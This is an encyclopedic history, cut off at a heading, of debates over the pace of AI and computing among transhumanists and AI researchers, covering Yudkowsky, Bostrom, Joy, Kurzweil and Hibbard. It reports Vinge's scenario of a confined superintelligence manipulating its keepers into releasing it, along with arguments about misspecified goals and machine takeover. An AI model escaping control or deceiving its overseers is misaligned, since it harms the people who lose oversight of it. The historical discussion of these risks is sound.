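# Accelerationist and cautious attitudes to advanced computing among transhumanists and AI researchers, from the late 2000s to 2026

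## Who was arguing, and about what

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human ability. Many transhumanists of the late 2000s also expected machines to surpass human intelligence in the twenty-first century, as did a small number of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. They disagreed about whether this should happen sooner or later. Some wanted faster computers and faster progress in AI because delay would postpone the benefits. Others thought each gain in computing power made a disaster easier to cause unless someone first worked out how to give such machines safe goals.

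In this report, accelerationists are people who wanted computing or AI to progress faster, and cautious people are those who wanted AI delayed, or made conditional on safety work, because of its dangers. Both labels are applied in hindsight. Most of the cautious still hoped for advanced AI eventually, but opponents still called some of them Luddites, after the English machine-breakers of the 1810s.

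The people arguing were few and mostly outside academic computer science, but their dispute lasted. The Singularity Institute was founded as a nonprofit in 2000 to speed up AI development, but by 2024 it was calling for an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than humans.

### The vocabulary

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially. He first estimated that it doubled every year, then revised this to about every two years (Wood 2008, *Anticipating the singularity*). That is Moore's law in the strict sense, but in the debates of the 2000s people used the phrase loosely for the falling price of computing power. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years.

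Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads postcodes. The organisers of AGI-08, the first academic conference under that name, called it the "original and ultimate goal of AI".

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, also in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the name Singularity to the point beyond which human forecasting would fail, and he expected the means of creating superhuman intelligence within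 thirty years. A very fast intelligence explosion is called a hard takeoff.

Moore's law and the intelligence explosion are separate claims. In his sceptical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that even an intelligence that doubled every two years would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most writers on the explosion have had in mind much faster, hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate itself rises until the curve approaches infinity at a finite date. In one such model, which Thorstad takes from a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Steady improvement in chips does not produce such a curve, so predicting one requires the further assumption that machines improve themselves and that each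 improvement makes the next come sooner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher around whose work the Singularity Institute grew, coined the term "Friendly AI" for a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it rewrites itself. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In 2008, Wood explained the idea to a worried reader, describing friendliness built in "at a very deep level". He thought the project was tough but somewhat plausible.

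Whole brain emulation, or uploading, is a different route to machine intelligence. It copies a mind without anyone having to understand it fully. Bostrom describes the steps in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). First, a laboratory scans a particular brain in fine detail, perhaps by putting thin slices through microscopes. Software then reconstructs the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a supercomputer runs the combined model. If this worked, the result would have the original person's memory and personality, though transhumanists differed on whether it would *be* that person.

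An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of what humanity could have become. The second half of the definition allows both sides to use the concept. A hostile superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe, and so, arguably, would a civilisation that never managed to build a superintelligence and stagnated.

### The groups

The Foresight Institute is the oldest of these organisations. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded it in California in 1986 to prepare the world for molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom) and to promote its safe use. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom, who was part of the scene, thinks the Institute's mailing list was probably more important than its conferences, because many people in the mid-1990s first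 met transhumanist ideas there. Extropianism had a clear libertarian leaning at first. One of More's principles was "spontaneous order", which he later replaced with "open society". That background helps to explain why proposals for government control of AI won so little support among people who took its dangers seriously.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce started the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement more academically respectable than earlier groups had been and partly to include people of all political views. When Bostrom wrote his history of the movement, the Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all its work. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and the Association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008.

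The newer groups were more concerned with AI. They included the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford University opened in 2005 with Bostrom as director. The Oxford institute studied existential risks and other large questions. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had long exchanges on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, which began in 2006 with the institute's backing. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new community blog, LessWrong, where much of the later argument took place.

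All of these circles met at the Singularity Summit. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release for the first summit to the Extropians' list. The speakers included Bostrom, Drexler, Peterson, More and Yudkowsky, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had just popularized the subject. The sponsors included the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's hedge fund, and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student chapter of the World Transhumanist Association. In *Reserve now for summit with Drexler Kurzweil Hofstadter Thiel Jurvetson etc moi*, the Foresight Institute urged readers to book early.

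Accounts differ slightly on whose event the Summit was. The longevity blog Fight Aging! called the Singularity Institute the driving force in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. Tyler Emerson, then the Institute's executive director, corrected this in an update to the post, saying that it was a Stanford event with the Institute as one of its co-sponsors, and that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. *Singularity Summit*, a page the Institute published under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credits the founding to the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel. The Institute was soon running the event. The first Summit was free. Myers (2009) reported in *Machine Intelligence*, for *Forbes*, that the fourth, held in New York in October 2009, drew more than 800 people and that a weekend ticket cost $498.

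The people most eager to build AGI had their own meetings, and they heard about its dangers there too. Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, had helped to organise a small workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Goertzel (2007), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, invited readers of Yudkowsky's mailing list SL4 to its larger successor, AGI-08, in Memphis in March 2008. The programme of AGI-08 was mostly technical, with sessions on reasoning, learning and cognitive architecture. A year later the organisers gave a full day to the consequences of AGI. AGI-09's *The Future of AI* announced a talk by Hanson on the economics of AI, a panel on hard takeoff, and a debate between the researchers Hugo de Garis and J. Storrs Hall titled "Artilect War or Utopia?" ("artilect" is de Garis's word for a godlike artificial intellect). Selmer Bringsjord's talk was titled "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill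 Us All".

Membership of an organisation was a poor guide to a person's views, as Ben Goertzel's case shows. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile from around 2008, lists him as simultaneously chief executive of Novamente, chair of the coming AGI conference and Director of Research at the Singularity Institute. Integral Life's *Ben Goertzel* also lists him as vice chairman of Humanity+. In *Ben Goertzel*, radical_negative_one records that he rejected the Institute's arguments about the need for Friendly AI. The Institute, which warned of unsafe AGI, still funded his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, jointly with Novamente.

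### What nearly all of them believed

Almost everyone at these meetings accepted that AGI was possible, that it could arrive within the century and that it could be very good for humanity. Kurzweil was the most exact about dates. He told the press in 2006 that computers would pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that a judge would take them for human. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed people at AGI-09 and found that most expected human-level AI within decades but disagreed strongly about the timing and about which milestone would come first. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the 21 respondents' median estimates were a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported median estimates of a 10% chance of human-level machine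 intelligence by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

These numbers describe one community and are weak evidence about anything beyond it, because people who travel to an AGI conference have mostly decided already that AGI is a serious prospect. Sandberg and Bostrom called their group small and self-selected. The mood was different outside that community. A Berkeley doctoral student in computer science told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity.

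There was less agreement about an intelligence explosion than about AGI itself. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some transhumanists thought a singularity was likely, while others thought AI would probably never bring very sudden change. Thorstad has since argued strongly for the second view. He accepts that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only the predicted growth rates, arguing that good ideas usually become harder to find as a field matures. Someone who shared that doubt in 2008 had less reason to fear that a fast project would get out of control, and less reason to expect extraordinary benefits from one.

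Even the gloomier participants described the benefits warmly. Wood imagined cheap drugs for diseases worldwide and machines that could defuse hurricanes. But he wrote that if the Singularity went badly, the outcome would be much worse than in the films, where humans at least get to fight. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president in 2009, told Myers that humans afterwards would be "as powerless as jellyfish".

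### Three questions that often ran together

Being for or against "progress" in this dispute could mean taking a position on any of at least three questions: how fast hardware should improve, how fast people should write the software for AGI, and which technology should come first.

Hardware and software can advance separately. Wood reports a calculation by Geordie Rose of the computer company D-Wave, which Yudkowsky had been citing. To factor a 75-digit number, a 2007 supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, would take ten years using the methods of 1977, while a 1977 Apple II would take three years using the methods of 2007. Better mathematics had therefore sped up factoring more than better machines had over those thirty years. Factoring may overstate how much mathematics helps with other problems, but the example makes it hard to use Moore's law to predict when AGI will arrive. Perhaps the chips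 of 2008 were already sufficient for AGI and only the ideas were missing, in which case slower progress in chips would have done little for safety. But if brute force had to make up for poor ideas, chips mattered a great deal.

Bostrom's topic at the first Singularity Summit was whether superintelligence would help to reduce other existential risks, such as war with advanced nanotechnology. If it would, there is a case for getting AI before nanotechnology, and a general slowdown would not help with that if it left the order unchanged. The order of arrival also matters for brain emulation. Someone might hope to see uploads before AGI, because an upload would at least start out with human values, and could therefore want both powerful supercomputers and slow progress in AI software. But human values do not guarantee good behaviour. Kurzweil hoped that AI would share our values because it would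 be part of us. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that the values of some humans had led to much misery for others.

### Four answers on pace

Transhumanists and AI researchers took four broad positions: speed everything up, leave AI alone and speed up the safety work, slow AI deliberately, or never build it.

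Goertzel represents the first. He titled a 2006 talk "Ten years to the Singularity if we really try", and the next year's version said nine. At the 2009 Summit he said seven, according to The New Atlantis (2009), which reported from the hall. All three counts point to 2016. The condition about really trying protects the forecast from refutation, but it also shows that he thought the obstacle was a lack of effort and money. The AGI-09 survey respondents were less sure that money would remove the obstacle. When asked to imagine $100 billion in funding (a misprint gave some of them $1 billion), they changed their dates by only a few years.

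Yudkowsky belongs under the second answer. He wanted the theory of Friendly AI finished before anyone completed an AGI, and did not ask governments to hold other developers back. Hibbard, who knew his views from years of argument online, described him as very clear about the dangers and equally clear in his contempt for regulation. Hibbard thought the Singularity Institute meant to build the first AI itself, and make it friendly, before governments could react. By this account, which is an opponent's, the plan was more active than "leave AI alone" suggests.

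Deliberately slowing AI development had the fewest open advocates. Among people around the first Summit, Hibbard came closest to being one. He asked for government regulation of intelligent machines, backed by a public movement like the one for consumer safety, and for treaties on intelligent weapons, but not for delay itself. He worked in the field, and presented a paper on machine learning at AGI-08. Three days before the 2006 Summit, he complained that, judging by the speakers' published statements, none of them would argue for regulating AI. He could not understand why the organisers had left out James Hughes, the sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association and the obvious person to make that case.

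The environmental writer Bill McKibben gave the fourth answer. Hibbard took him to want a total ban on all the radical new technologies, and thought this would be politically impossible, and shameful given the good the technologies could do. The organisers did invite McKibben. His talk appears in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* as "Being good enough", and he was due to deliver it from Maine by life-size three-dimensional video display.

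## From enthusiasm to the first calls for restraint, 1993 to 2005

### Hurrying towards the Singularity

Vernor Vinge was already uneasy about the Singularity in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also said the forecast could fail if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed. In that case, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress would level off before any machine produced greater-than-human intelligence.

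Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, no one could stop it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlawed such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first. Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge did not trust either method. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in a house by owners who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the owners' time, and within a few such years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to the prisoner's release. As for built-in rules, he thought that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted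 rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, and he wanted more attention paid to "intelligence amplification". This meant better interfaces between people and computers, chess tournaments for mixed human and computer teams, and networks that made a group more effective than its members. He expected this to be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone, though he did not ask for cuts to AI research. If things went wrong, he expected the result to be "pretty bad", and human extinction was only one of the possibilities he listed.

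Most Extropians were more cheerful. Max More's Extropian Principles of the early 1990s included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism", and many people on the mailing list expected technology to defeat ageing in time for them to benefit. Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. In 1996 he published an essay online, *Staring into the Singularity*, in which he supposed that computing speed doubles for every two years of research and that AIs as clever as humans take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The intervals add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite. The calculation ignores everything that faster thinking does not speed up, such as building factories and waiting for experiments. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible,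 because about 150,000 people were dying every day and he thought it could prevent these deaths.

### The assumption that a smarter mind would be a better one

Twelve years later Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts about how wrong he had been. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces his enthusiasm to a book he read at nine, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, which answered the 1970s predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up seeing history as a long struggle by scientists and engineers against the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. He particularly disliked anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, and suspected them of wanting either easy applause or regulation heavy enough to stop the technology.

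In 2008 he still thought much of this was right. He gave the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, citing an estimate that its slow approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. Regulators tend to err towards caution because the victims of a bad drug are visible and the victims of a delay are not. He later came to see his mistake as thinking that he would be right as long as he avoided everything the opponents of technology did.

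Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about molecular nanotechnology. Other technophiles claimed that defending against hostile nanomachines would be easy, and some talked of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that nobody could secure even computer networks, where engineers can observe and control every bit. He had previously thought only of individual lives, but by the end of the argument he had noticed for the first time that the whole human future was at risk.

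He decided that AI had to go "full steam ahead" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to build AI as fast as possible, and now he had a new reason to do so. The Singularity Institute, which originally aimed to speed up AI, dates from this period.

A problem about morality finally changed his mind. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which he posted two days after *Raised in Technophilia*, describes his 1997 belief that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. He had even argued for ignoring the alternative. If life had a meaning, a superintelligence would be better than humans at finding it, and if it had none, nothing would be lost whatever the machine did. Either way, the best thing to do was to build it quickly.

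The argument depends on the assumption that a moral truth would bind every possible mind, so that a machine would act on it simply because it understood it. Around 2000 Yudkowsky began working out how he could give an AI its goals, at first only as a fallback in case no such truth existed. As he thought about the problem more technically, he found less reason to expect good behaviour from intelligence alone, because a mind can be very good at reaching its goals whatever they are. By his own account, he resisted this conclusion for some time before accepting that his earlier plans could have killed everyone if they had worked.

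Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length paper from 2001, already treats it as an open question in its abstract whether an artificial mind will be benevolent or hostile. It separates that question from how to create the mind, and offers a design for a benevolent one. Yudkowsky still wanted a superintelligence to prevent the same deaths, but he now thought somebody had to solve the problem of its goals first.

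He wrote this memoir years later, using his own mistakes to teach readers how to reason, and it may make the change seem tidier than it was. Its broad outline fits what he published at the time. It also explains why he later had so little patience with AI researchers who expected their machines to turn out well, a view he had once held and argued for at length.

### Giving up dangerous knowledge

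The first call for restraint to reach a large public came from Bill Joy, who was outside these circles. He was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. *Wired* magazine printed his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000. *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), published later, is a much shorter version that he had given as a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999.

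Joy began with hardware. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, summarized the essay for a New Jersey newspaper and reported that Joy expected molecular electronics to keep up with Moore's law for another thirty years. Joy expected ordinary machines in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would take about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.

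Joy argued that people would use such machines to design organisms and devices on a screen. His three examples were genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he explained that as these fields become more computational, the barrier to making things in them falls and finally disappears. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and large plants, which governments could watch, but the new technologies would need only knowledge, so he wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

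Self-replication made this worse because an engineered virus or a nanomachine that copies itself, unlike a bomb that explodes once, keeps spreading after its maker has lost control of it, and nobody may be able to stop it. Defence would be much harder than attack, because a defender has to stop every pathogen, including new ones, and an attacker needs only one. Joy's argument about AI concerned robots. He thought that once someone had built an intelligent robot, it would be a small step to robots that made improved copies of themselves and competed with humans for resources.

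Joy called for relinquishment, by which he meant restricting work on the most dangerous technologies by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Markoff, 2000). He denied being a Luddite and cited the US government's decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. He wanted scientists and engineers to adopt strict codes of ethics so that others could verify compliance.

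He was much less clear about how this would work. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), he said that people's actions, the information or the tools would have to be restricted. He suggested unpublished patents but admitted that they might make things worse. He told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. He called the speed of personal computers largely out of his hands, though he had sent copies of the article to Gordon Moore and to Andy Grove of Intel.

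Joy also gave different accounts of whom he feared. He told Salon that he was not worried about companies, and that the danger was "crazy people" with powerful tools. He told Walker that he worried less about a film villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous result. The difference matters for policy because keeping tools away from the public might stop a lone killer but would not prevent an accident inside a well-run laboratory authorized to use them.

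Some of Joy's opponents accepted that machines might replace humans and did not mind. At a Stanford forum in 2000, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that intelligent machines would be a higher form of evolution, and that people should be proud to create them even if the machines wiped out humanity. Joy answered that humans had stopped living by Darwinian rules long ago. People had chosen to create constitutions and social safety nets, he said, and they could also choose what to do about machines.

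Kurzweil's disagreement with Joy was narrower than their public debates suggested. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears about self-replication and claimed some credit for alerting him to the dangers. He often found himself defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But he rejected such a broad remedy. He argued that nobody could give up nanotechnology as a field, because miniaturisation in every industry was leading to it and it was not a single project. A ban, in his view, would push the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the expertise to themselves. He thought it would also deny treatment to millions of people with cancer and ruin any country that kept to it while others did not.

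Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs instead of broadly banning work in a field. One example was a Foresight Institute proposal that nanotechnologists not build anything able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", in which a replicator has to get its copying instructions from a secure central server, so cutting off the server stops the copying. Kurzweil also saw a role for governments, through regulation and police surveillance, and called for technological "immune systems".

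Kurzweil took comfort from the history of computer viruses. Defences had developed alongside them, and he put the damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. He expected people to respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill. But the world had learned to handle computer viruses by surviving thousands of them, and that experience is no guide to the case Joy had described, in which the first serious failure cannot be reversed. Kurzweil's examples also dealt with physical replicators. He offered no comparable rule for the intelligent robots on Joy's list, and it is hard to see what could play the role of the central server if a machine can outthink the people who run the server.

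In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid argued that Joy and the optimists made the same mistake of looking only at technology, which was why Joy saw nothing that could restrain it. They recalled a physicist who in 1940 promised household nuclear power and cars that ran on uranium. As late as 1974, experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but cost, protest, regulation and technical trouble kept the number to about 100. Genetically modified crops seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years consumers, farmers and courts in several countries had stopped many of them.

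Brown and Duguid's argument that society restrains technology is a good reply to anyone who predicts the future from a growth curve, but it is less reassuring about AI. Society restrained nuclear power and modified crops after people had seen them and disliked them, and both were slow, visible and dependent on customers. Someone who expected a hard takeoff had no reason to think that protest would have time to form. Brown and Duguid did not expect one, and they listed strong AI among the technologies that always seem about to arrive.

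### What a delay costs

After Joy and Kurzweil had argued about whether to give up a technology, Bostrom asked what order technologies should arrive in. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) grew out of a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering, according to his announcement of it, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. He conceded much of the case against bans, accepting that if a technology is feasible and profitable, someone will probably build it. But he argued that people can still influence how fast each one develops. His principle of differential technological development was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for instance, that means speeding up vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs and holding back anything that helps to make weapons.

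Superintelligence does not fit on either side of that line, because it is dangerous in itself but might also protect against all the other dangers. Bostrom's view at the time was close to the young Yudkowsky's. He thought superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, because otherwise humanity would have to survive nanotechnology unaided and then face superintelligence anyway. Writing on the ethics of AI in 2003, he concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimise the total risk.

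The argument depends on how much "as soon as possible" conflicts with "with great care". It assumes that superintelligence would be about equally dangerous whenever it arrived. If ten more years of work on its goals would make it much safer, waiting could be the better choice, provided that nanotechnology was also delayed so that superintelligence still came first. Bostrom insisted that the designers must give the machine motives friendly to humans, since it might become too powerful for anyone to stop, but he did not estimate how long it would take to learn how to do this.

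In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while the energy of the stars goes unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars, and that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each, or 10⁵⁵ in total. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. With lives of a century each, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubted that simulated people count, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

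Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, though he acknowledged that these numbers seem to make an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically delay or hasten technology by only years or decades, so a delay would lose a small part of the future while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

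A simple model gives the same figure. Suppose the resources stay usable for *T* years and produce value at a steady rate, so a delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d/T* of the total. Lowering the risk of losing everything by an amount *r* is worth the delay if *r* is greater than *d/T*. If *T* is a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 10 million years. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

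For anyone who accepts its ethics, the paper establishes that the direct loss from waiting hardly matters. Its arithmetic does not show that a delay would lower the risk. A delay might raise it, if the wait left the world exposed to a war or an engineered plague that a superintelligence could have prevented.

The argument depends heavily on its ethical assumptions. Bostrom also considered a utilitarian who counts only people who exist now or will come to exist, not merely possible people. On this view, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a terrible disaster but comparable in size to poverty and disease. If there is even a one per cent chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy far-future technologies, speed also becomes important in its own right, because old age kills people while they wait. This utilitarian therefore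 has to weigh death by ageing against death by catastrophe.

So two transhumanists could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how fast to proceed. Many hoped that they, their friends and their parents would escape death, and for them the second calculation was the natural one. The first came to dominate among people who worked on existential risk. Its influence appears in their vocabulary. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers mostly use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand into space, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from expanding late.

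### The burden of proof

Max More, who had also written a reply to Joy, addressed public policy and criticized the precautionary principle, which by then was part of environmental treaties and European law. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The stricter Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a new activity.

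In 2004, More published his alternative, the Proactionary Principle. Its premise is that people's freedom to innovate is valuable and even critical to humanity. Under the principle, anyone who wants to restrict a technology must judge its risks by the available science, not popular fear, and must account for both the harm the restriction would do and the opportunities it would close off. Restrictions should be proportionate to the likely harm. More was making the same complaint that Yudkowsky made about drug approval, but as a general rule for governments.

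More's principle is a sound correction to the Wingspread version, because a regulator who must prevent every possible harm and never has to count the benefits will forbid too much. It is also less reckless than its name suggests, since it allows restrictions where the expected harm is large enough. But it relies on learning from experience, and in a longer version from 2005 More asked people to deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones. Superintelligence was entirely hypothetical, so a person who followed that rule would leave it until last. If Yudkowsky or Bostrom was right, people might then have no chance to learn from the experience.

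### Who would choose the machine's goals

Bill Hibbard agreed with the Singularity Institute that superintelligent machines would be dangerous, but disagreed about who should make them safe. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings, Hibbard says that his 2001 article "Super-intelligent Machines" defines his basic position. In the article, he proposed that designers should first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They should then build this learned recognition into more powerful machines as their most basic motive, so that human happiness rewards the machines and unhappiness punishes them.

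In May 2003 Hibbard published a critique of the Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI, objecting mainly that they left out politics. Yudkowsky had argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that any rules Congress passed would probably be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would tend to have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to get friendliness right. Hibbard thought history showed that it was unwise to trust individuals' good intentions. He also expected corporations and governments, rather than researchers, to decide what the machines were for. Corporations would build the largest machines and give them goals that served profit, while governments would give theirs goals that served political and military power. He therefore wanted regulation and a public movement, and was still asking for both in 2006. The regulation would include an agency with the power to inspect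 AI projects and enforce the rules.

Yudkowsky's reply dealt mainly with the design. In a paper on AI risk that he circulated in 2006, he used Hibbard's happiness detector as an example of how a well-meant goal goes wrong. If humans trained the detector on examples such as smiling faces, a superintelligence seeking more of whatever it rewarded might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. Hibbard objected that June that this assumed an absurdly poor version of his idea, because such a powerful machine could easily tell a tiny picture from a happy person. Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that he did not doubt the machine could tell them apart, but questioned which of the two its training would lead it to pursue.

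Yudkowsky had the better argument on that point, because understanding what people mean does not make a machine care about it. He had abandoned his own belief of 1997 for the same reason. But this did not answer Hibbard's political question, which was whose intentions a machine would serve if someone did learn how to give it exactly the goals they intended. The Institute's reply in these years was essentially that it was confident the right people would get there first. Hibbard kept returning to the subject in letters, reviews and talks, and complained in October 2005 that Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, though a good book, did not deal adequately with the dangers of AI. He also kept working on the technical problem, and in December 2012 the Singularity Institute gave him its prize for the best AGI safety paper at that year's AGI conference and made him a research associate.

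## Why some wanted AI sooner, 2005 to 2010

People who wanted AI sooner gave five main reasons. Tens of millions of people die every year, and AI might save them. It could protect humanity from other dangerous technologies, above all nanotechnology. The conditions that allow rapid progress might not last. A country that held back would lose its lead to a worse one. Some also thought intelligent machines would be worthy successors to humanity, even if humanity did not survive them. Several of these reasons drew on Ray Kurzweil's picture of history, in which progress speeds up by itself.

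### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) set out the theory he later expanded in *The Singularity Is Near*. He thought that every evolutionary process uses the methods of one stage to create the next, so each stage comes sooner and progress is exponential. Biological evolution eventually produced an animal that could reason and make tools, and people use each generation of tools to build a better one. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself grows. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but Kurzweil expected a new method to take over each time.

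Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covered only the latest part of the curve, because the machines before integrated circuits used electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes and then single transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but computing to keep accelerating.

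Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000. If the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth, the total is 20,460 years. (A rate that rises smoothly gives about 15,000.) Under the decade-by-decade count, the first hundred years' worth of progress takes only 25 years. Kurzweil used that figure against a Nobel laureate who had said that self-replicating nanomachines were a century away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a century of work at the current rate, but thought people would finish it in 25 years.

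Transistors and dollars can be counted, but there is no agreed way to measure "progress" in general, so the shape of the curve depends largely on which inventions someone chooses to mark a new stage. Kurzweil's argument was stronger for single technologies. His example in *Expect exponential progress* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2008) was the Human Genome Project. Halfway through the project, researchers had collected only 1 per cent of the genome, but the amount was doubling every year, and seven doublings of 1 per cent come to more than 100 per cent.

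People who accepted the law saw rapid progress as normal in history. The trend had continued through the Depression and two world wars, so trying to slow it seemed futile. Delay also seemed harmful, because a year lost on the steep part of the curve would mean losing far more progress than a year lost earlier. Kurzweil expected the new intelligence to remain part of human civilisation, so he did not see the steep part mainly as a threat. But he did acknowledge the danger. He wrote in 2001 that progress would "literally get out of our control". According to *Singularity Summit Coverage* (Notaro, 2009), a report for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, he called unfriendly AI the biggest threat to humanity at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

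But a law of this kind is a forecast, and if progress accelerates whatever people do, they have no reason to campaign for or against faster progress.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shared Kurzweil's values but rejected his forecast. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he wrote that if he could press a button to free the world from disease and death, he would hesitate for about five seconds. But he saw progress in transport and energy slowing down, and he guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries, or even millennia. Yudkowsky disagreed with both men in a comment below the post. He thought Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, because AI depends on research breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. For the same reason, he thought Aaronson could not know that AI was far away. Heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years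 off, or impossible, when they were only five years off. He thought a person could reject Kurzweil's curve entirely and still need to prepare for AI soon.

### People die while we wait

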